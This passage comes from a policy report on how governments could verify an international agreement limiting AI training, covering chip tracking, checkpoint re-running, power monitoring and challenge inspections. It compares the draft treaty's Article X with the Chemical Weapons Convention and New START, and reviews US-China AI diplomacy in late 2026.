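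A verifier can check that a declared training run is genuine by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier re-runs the computation between two of them and compares the result with the later copy. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small clusters that both sides have secured. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how close the match must be.

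Scher and Thiergart combine these methods in what they call "compute accounting". The operator lists what all its chips did, and the verifier checks samples from the list. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Chips that log traces of their own activity for later checking could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues. But the two governments would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

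### How ready the methods are

| Method | Researchers' estimate of readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Technically possible now (Scher and Thiergart); established (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Return requests and location by reply time | Possible in about a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then a year to make and fit (Scher and Thiergart) |
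| New chips with secure location reporting | At least two years, plus over a year to replace most existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Network taps, power sensors and on-chip logs | Probably possible to evade until research makes substantial progress (Baker and colleagues) |

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could do so after five years of serious effort.

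The estimates for locating chips by reply time differ partly because they were made with different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling harder and more expensive. Scher and Thiergart assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is the more relevant case for a treaty between major powers.

Experiments in 2026 made power sensors look more promising than they did when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. But the work so far consists of simulations and tests on individual chips, and nobody has shown that such a system can withstand a determined government at a large site.

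### Which violations suit a surprise visit

| Suspected violation | What would remain after a day's notice | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared data center | The building, its power and cooling, and most of the chips | A surprise visit, once someone has found the site |
| A hidden cluster of a few chips | Almost nothing | Chip tracking and informants |
| Missing declared chips | Gaps in the inventory, unless the owner can borrow chips | Surprise checks of serial numbers |
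| Forbidden connections between chips | Possibly the cables, which staff can unplug quickly | Seals, with surprise visits to check them |
| Running chips that should be off | Nothing visible once staff switch them off | Continuous power readings and cameras |
| Forbidden training on declared chips | Very little | Continuous monitoring and re-running of samples |
| Tampering with monitoring equipment | Broken seals or gaps in the records | A surprise visit |

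Surprise visits are most useful when a violation involves large physical objects, but they can also protect the equipment that monitors computing. An operator who tampered with a sensor or ran a cable around a network tap could leave physical traces. Regular visits at short notice would make such evasion riskier, even if inspectors never caught a training run directly.

### Model weights, customers and military work

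Data centers hold at least three kinds of secrets. The first is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has most of what the developer spent its money on. The second is customer data, which can include medical records and private conversations. The third is military and intelligence work, which agencies may run in the same buildings or in their own.

Managed access could protect much of the host's confidential information during a physical inspection. The host could turn off screens, cover labels that identify customers and keep inspectors away from keyboards. As under New START, inspectors could leave their phones outside and ask the host to take photographs. Random selective access would also suit server halls, because their racks are more alike than the rooms of most laboratories.

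But some secrets are what the inspectors have come to check. They cannot count chips without learning how much computing power the site has, or trace cables without learning how the operator connects its chips. Governments would have to agree in advance to share that information, as the United States and Russia did with the locations of their missiles.

Military sites are the hardest case. If a treaty exempted them, a state could move its forbidden training there. The draft treaty would instead vary the methods according to how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be used for AI. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover even very secret uses, so they look for methods that reveal only whether the operator kept the rules. They also advise keeping AI data centers away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see less by accident.

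### When inspectors are themselves a security risk

A government might object that the risk of inspectors stealing secrets outweighs the security that inspections provide. An inspector could be an intelligence officer who plants a device or studies the building for a later break-in. The monitoring equipment could also leak secrets. Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of covert compute that other researchers have worked out the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a sensor sensitive enough to identify a workload might also reveal how a model works. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal less than a fast probe on each chip, but inspectors would also learn less from it.

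Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this with simple optical parts that both sides can inspect. A splitter copies the light in the cable that carries hashes to the verifier, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Harack and colleagues propose a data center verified by both sides, where computers could check secret material and report only the result. New START dealt with a similar fear by letting the host examine the visitors' neutron detectors before the detectors came near a missile.

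In principle, these proposals address the fear of stolen data well, but they do less to address the fear of letting inspectors into the building. Inspectors working for a foreign intelligence service may be more skilled than the cleaners, electricians and repair crews an operator already admits, although escorts could watch the inspectors more closely. Hosts will probably accept fixed equipment they have examined more readily than frequent visits by people who handle the servers.

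### Who would do the inspecting

Human inspectors cannot provide continuous monitoring on a large scale. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for shifts and leave. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 100 sites would therefore take about 1,000 people, more than three times the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring.

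A technician could learn to read serial numbers and check seals fairly quickly, but judging whether a re-run training sample is genuine, or whether an odd power reading is a fault, takes experience with large AI systems. AI companies pay people with that experience far more than governments and international agencies usually can, so an inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Former employees of those companies would know where to look, but they might also own shares in them or hope to return.

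Governments are far from having such a workforce. Avellar and Grunewald report that in July 2026 BIS, the American agency that already checks exported chips, was struggling to use even its existing methods because of a small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration had requested for the agency for 2027 would not close the gap.

They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, who could pay more and hire faster. That may work for export controls, where one government sets the rules, but under a treaty, a rival state would have little reason to trust auditors that the host government had approved or the inspected company was paying. The rival state could accept them for routine counts and send its own specialists to check a sample of their work, which would need far fewer experts than inspecting every site.

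## Proposed rules for challenge inspections of AI compute

Most proposals for inspecting data centers describe what inspectors could check but not who may send them. The main exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would start monitoring at 16 chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, published it in November 2025. Article X sets out rules for challenge inspections, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

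Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want irregularities in monitoring data to trigger inspections automatically. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists challenge inspections as an option but also calls New START's 18 visits a year a "suggestive precedent" for data centers. The table compares these ideas with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its New START column shows how that treaty's terms would look if governments copied them for AI.

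| | Draft treaty, Article X | Automatic triggers (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | New START-style quota | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | An anomaly in monitoring data | None needed | A member's suspicion of a violation |
| Who can stop it | Any member of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Not specified | No one | 31 of 41 council members |
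| Notice period | Up to 24 hours from the council's decision | Not specified | About a day | About five days at an undeclared site |
| Quota | 20 a year on each member's territory | Not specified | 18 a year for each side | None |
| Inspectors | People approved by both sides | Staff of a new international body | Citizens of the visiting state | International staff, none from either side |
| Scope | Any suspected site in a member state | Sites that the monitoring covers | Declared sites | Any site in a member state |

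### Article X of the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty, any member can request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, such as a hidden data center or a forbidden training run. The request goes to the Executive Council, which can ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. The council can also act without a request if analysts in the treaty's technical body bring it evidence. It approves inspections by consensus.

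Once the council calls for an inspection, the inspected country must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people or vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting and the inspected country must approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists that the technical body helps to keep. A country must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year on its territory, unless the council changes the limit by consensus. The inspectors give the council only information relevant to the treaty.

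These terms are tougher on the host than the chemical convention's, which give it more time and allow no searches of people. Searching people makes sense because an employee could carry several chips in a rucksack or a trained model on a disk. But someone could also send the model over a network, which Article X does not address. In the United States, foreign officials who searched a company's employees would probably also face a court challenge.

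Inspectors may struggle to reach the exits in time. The draft suggests that they should be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours, but a hidden site could be much more remote. A team flying in from another continent might spend most of the 24 hours travelling. Inspectors who already live in the country could arrive sooner, and there might be many of them, since the draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared data centers. Article X would work better if it explicitly gave them this job.

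A suspected state that sits on the council also gets more than 24 hours' warning. It takes part in the council's discussion, and the 24 hours begin only when the council decides. The council has no deadline for deciding. The draft's dispute procedure gives even more warning, because the accuser first asks the other state for an explanation and waits up to five days for it. A government that wanted surprise would skip that procedure and use Article X directly.

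### How the 16-chip rule makes inspections easier

An operator can delete all evidence of what its chips were computing within a day. The draft treaty's rule on chip clusters partly avoids this problem. Chips with more combined computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility if they are in one place or have fast links between them. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, exceed the limit. If inspectors find them in an undeclared warehouse, they have established a violation, even if the chips are switched off.

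The host could still load three servers into a van before the inspectors arrive. The drafters rate inspections as very useful for verifying clusters of 100 or more H100-equivalents, but say inspections "can't be relied on" for clusters of 16. For clusters that small, they trust whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market for chips more.

The rule would also take time to apply. Article V gives governments 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities, but according to an appendix, they will probably need two years to find the smallest ones. Until then, a government could plausibly say it had not found a privately owned cluster of 50 chips. The appendix also suggests visiting every aluminum smelter in case one has become a secret data center. If those visits counted toward the limit of 20 a year, inspectors would need three years to check a country with 60 smelters.

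Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join such a treaty because China claims it as its own territory. Under the proposal, Taiwan would instead accept routine or challenge inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

### Can the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China can each block a challenge inspection on their own territory. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus under Article III, and neither Article III nor Article X requires a member to stand aside when the suspected site is on its own territory. Each can also block inspections of an ally, and any other country that suspects one of them has to persuade both.

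The chemical convention has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused has no vote. The proposed rules include much of the convention's procedure but omit this rule, which makes an inspection hard to block.

Either side could block New START's joint commission too, but American inspectors did not need its approval to visit a Russian base. The draft treaty gives the United States and China stronger rights at declared data centers, where monitoring is continuous. American and Chinese inspectors must approve medium-sized training runs in person before they start. The veto matters at undeclared sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

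The consensus rule also forces the accuser to show its evidence to the accused. To get China to agree to an inspection in China, the United States would have to explain its suspicions, and China might then identify any informant. Informants who go to the technical body run a similar risk. The draft protects their names but also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A report from an engineer at a secret Chinese site would therefore reach the Chinese government, which could look for clues to its author. The engineer would be safer going directly to a foreign government, which the draft also allows.

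### A defense of the veto, and how to repair it

Other parts of the draft treaty suggest how its drafters might defend the veto. The drafters expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence. Each country keeps its own verification effort, and members may not interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. If a member has credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence, Article XII lets it take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The council reviews these actions but does not have to approve them beforehand. So if China vetoed an inspection, it would know that the United States could still act on its own suspicions.

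This defense is partly right, since no treaty can physically force China or the United States to let inspectors into a military base. But the rules determine whether a refusal breaks the treaty. A state that keeps inspectors out violates the chemical convention, while a state that vetoes an inspection under the draft would be acting lawfully, so other governments would find it harder to treat the veto as a sign of guilt.

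Protective actions are also a poor substitute for an inspection, which is meant to settle a suspicion before anyone acts on it. After a Chinese veto, the United States would have to either leave its suspicion unresolved or attack a data center in a nuclear-armed country on evidence that nobody had checked on site. Its 1998 strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan carried less risk because Sudan could not retaliate.

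The simplest fix would be to take away the accused state's vote on its own inspection. On a council of two, the other member would then decide alone, so either the United States or China could get an inspection of the other by demanding one. The limit of 20 a year, which neither needs while it has a veto, would become the main protection against harassment. If the council later grew to seven or ten members, the chemical convention's voting rule would work better than consensus, which would give each new member a veto.

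The head of the technical body could also have an emergency power to send inspectors first and answer to the council afterward. The draft already lets this official tighten the 16-chip limit for 30 days when waiting would be dangerous. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so inspections would have to be exempt from that veto.

None of this would help if the accused could reject every inspector on the list, so the draft would need to limit the reasons for rejecting one, as New START does.

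An accused state could also leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it would a month after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months so that members can respond in time if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. He bases that figure on the fastest construction of a large data center so far. However, a shorter notice period would also let a state under suspicion leave sooner.

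### Inspections triggered by an alarm

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organization with a monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with any readings operators volunteer. An anomaly in the data could trigger an inspection even if no member had requested one. Members could also request inspections, and inspectors would make routine visits to the most important data centers.

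They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector, so verification should not depend on a state's willingness to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's record supports this conclusion better than it supports their explanation, since Russia could not have blocked an inspection in Syria. But triggering inspections automatically would also help when governments fear retaliation or exposing an informant, because nobody would have to make an accusation or present secret evidence.

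The group takes the test-ban treaty's worldwide sensor network as one of its models. But even under that treaty, a member has to request the inspection, so the automatic trigger would be new in arms control.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a network monitors 1,000 data centers and evaluates each one once a day. If it wrongly flags an innocent site once in every 1,000 evaluations, it will produce 365 false alarms a year. If it also detects one operator cheating once that year, only one of the 366 alarms is genuine. An inspectorate that could carry out 20 inspections a year would need each site to cause a false alarm no more than once in 50 years. Current methods produce far more false alarms than that. At one setting, the power meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated would raise about three a day at a single site.

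Responding to alarms in stages is better than making the trigger less sensitive, which would reduce false alarms but miss more disguised training runs. After a first alarm, the operator might have a few hours to explain it, for example by showing that a cooling system had failed. If the explanation did not fit the records, staff could check cameras and other sensors, and inspectors would travel only if doubt remained. Each stage gives a guilty operator more time to hide evidence, so this works only if equipment the operator cannot alter is already preserving it.

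Experienced people would have to judge these explanations. According to the group, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Automatic triggers would not remove politics from inspections either. Governments would argue about what counts as an anomaly, though they could do so before anyone knew which country would be flagged first. The group leaves the calibration of the triggers for later work. A cheating state could also withhold voluntary readings or falsify its electricity data. A multilateral AI treaty would therefore need a clause forbidding interference with other states' satellites and sensors, so that members could compare the network's data with their own. All ten such clauses in the group's treaty database come from bilateral treaties.

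### A quota of visits without accusations

A quota like New START's would avoid accusations and false alarms. The United States and China would exchange lists of data centers, and each could visit 18 of the other's sites a year at short notice, without giving a reason.

Suppose each country declares 200 data centers. Eighteen visits to different sites in a year would cover 9% of them, so if one site was breaking the rules, inspectors would have a 9% chance of visiting it. If ten sites were breaking the rules, the chance of visiting at least one would be 62%. A quota would therefore be suited to detecting violations that are common across a country's sites, such as tampering with seals or sensors. A secret training run at a single site would probably go undetected unless the monitoring equipment there was working.

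Equal quotas would be less fair for data centers than they were for missiles. Russia and the United States had forces of similar size. If one country declared 300 data centers and the other 100, 18 visits would cover 6% of the first country's sites and 18% of the second's. The two governments could set quotas in proportion to the number of sites or chips, but the country with more would have to accept more visits than it could make.

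Governments could also reach hidden sites by letting each side use a few of its visits, perhaps three out of 18, at any building in the other country. A state with a tip could use one of these visits without revealing the tip or even that it had one. With only three a year, it could not search the country at random or harass the host for long. The host would still worry about military sites that have nothing to do with AI, so the visits would need managed access. The draft treaty's 20 inspections a year could become such a quota if its drafters dropped the requirements for consensus and credible information.

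A quota would not help once a government decided to close its doors, as Russia did in 2022.

### Inspection as the price of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would first test advanced models and develop common safeguards. It would begin to monitor compliance in its fourth phase and try out data center audits and inspections only in the fifth. A separate agreement would give governments a reason to accept inspectors by allowing exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

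A country that depends on imported chips would then have a practical reason to cooperate without anyone having to accuse it first. This incentive is weaker for China, which is developing its own chip industry, and absent for the countries that control the supply. Belfield estimates that his plan would take years or decades.

### Why governments might refuse, or wait

Those who wrote the draft treaty accept that the United States and China are not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to it. Events since have mostly supported that view. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump declared at a summit in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he has also said both he and Xi want regulations. Neither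 remark comes close to an offer to admit inspectors.

China has a particular reason to refuse. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to a million H100s into the country despite American export controls. A register of serial numbers, or an American inspector's photographs of servers, would show the United States which chips those were and help it trace the sellers. Mint reports that the American government is already investigating suspected smugglers and moved in November to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips abroad over the internet. An agreement would probably have to let declared chips stay where they are and bar the use of the register in export prosecutions. American officials might see that as rewarding smuggling.

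Finke is more hopeful. He argues that states accepted IAEA inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive because they considered the danger of nuclear war unacceptable. He expects governments prepared to limit AI to be similarly worried. But the IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. Fear alone was evidently not enough for the United States and the Soviet Union, whose position was closest to that of the United States and China today. They came close to nuclear war in 1962 but did not agree to inspectors on each other's soil until 1987.

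Inspections may also be premature, because the methods for checking what chips have computed are not ready. This is a good reason to delay a treaty that depends on those methods, but a weaker reason to delay inspections of suspected secret sites under the 16-chip rule, where inspectors only need to recognize and count chips.

Waiting also makes inspection harder. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 16 chips to train today will take fewer than two in two years, and no inspectorate could search for clusters that small. The drafters would ban much AI research to slow this trend, but that ban would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips.

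Chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997 because the weapons have changed so little, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so negotiators would do better to put the right of access in the treaty itself and leave chip thresholds and equipment to a technical body that can revise them quickly.

### Access in late 2026

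No state has a right to inspect another's data centers. Outsiders' access to AI developers depends on the companies' consent or the law where they operate.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Later that month the heads of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary White House accord, which AP reported as a promise to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Through these commitments, people could learn how to check an AI developer from the inside. But the commitments give foreign governments no rights, and a company that abandoned them would not be breaking a treaty.

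The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission binding powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary, and fine companies that refuse. This is the closest thing to a foreign authority demanding access, but it applies to models on the European market and does not let officials enter a data center in Texas or Guizhou. The Act also exempts purely military systems.

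The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. In a September 2026 statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the AI Dialogue. Neither government mentioned inspections or sharing data center locations in its statement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

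On November 10 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described plans to exchange information on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even a written promise would be very hard to verify, because inspectors looking at a weapon or a command center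 could not tell whether a person would make the decision in a war.

The drafters sketched a possible path to the treaty, beginning with a joint declaration by the two leaders and research on verification. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels and tell each other in confidence where their data centers are. They would test methods of verifying chip use in the third stage and bring the full treaty, including Article X, into force in the fourth. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not announced an exchange of data center locations, which would give inspectors something to check.
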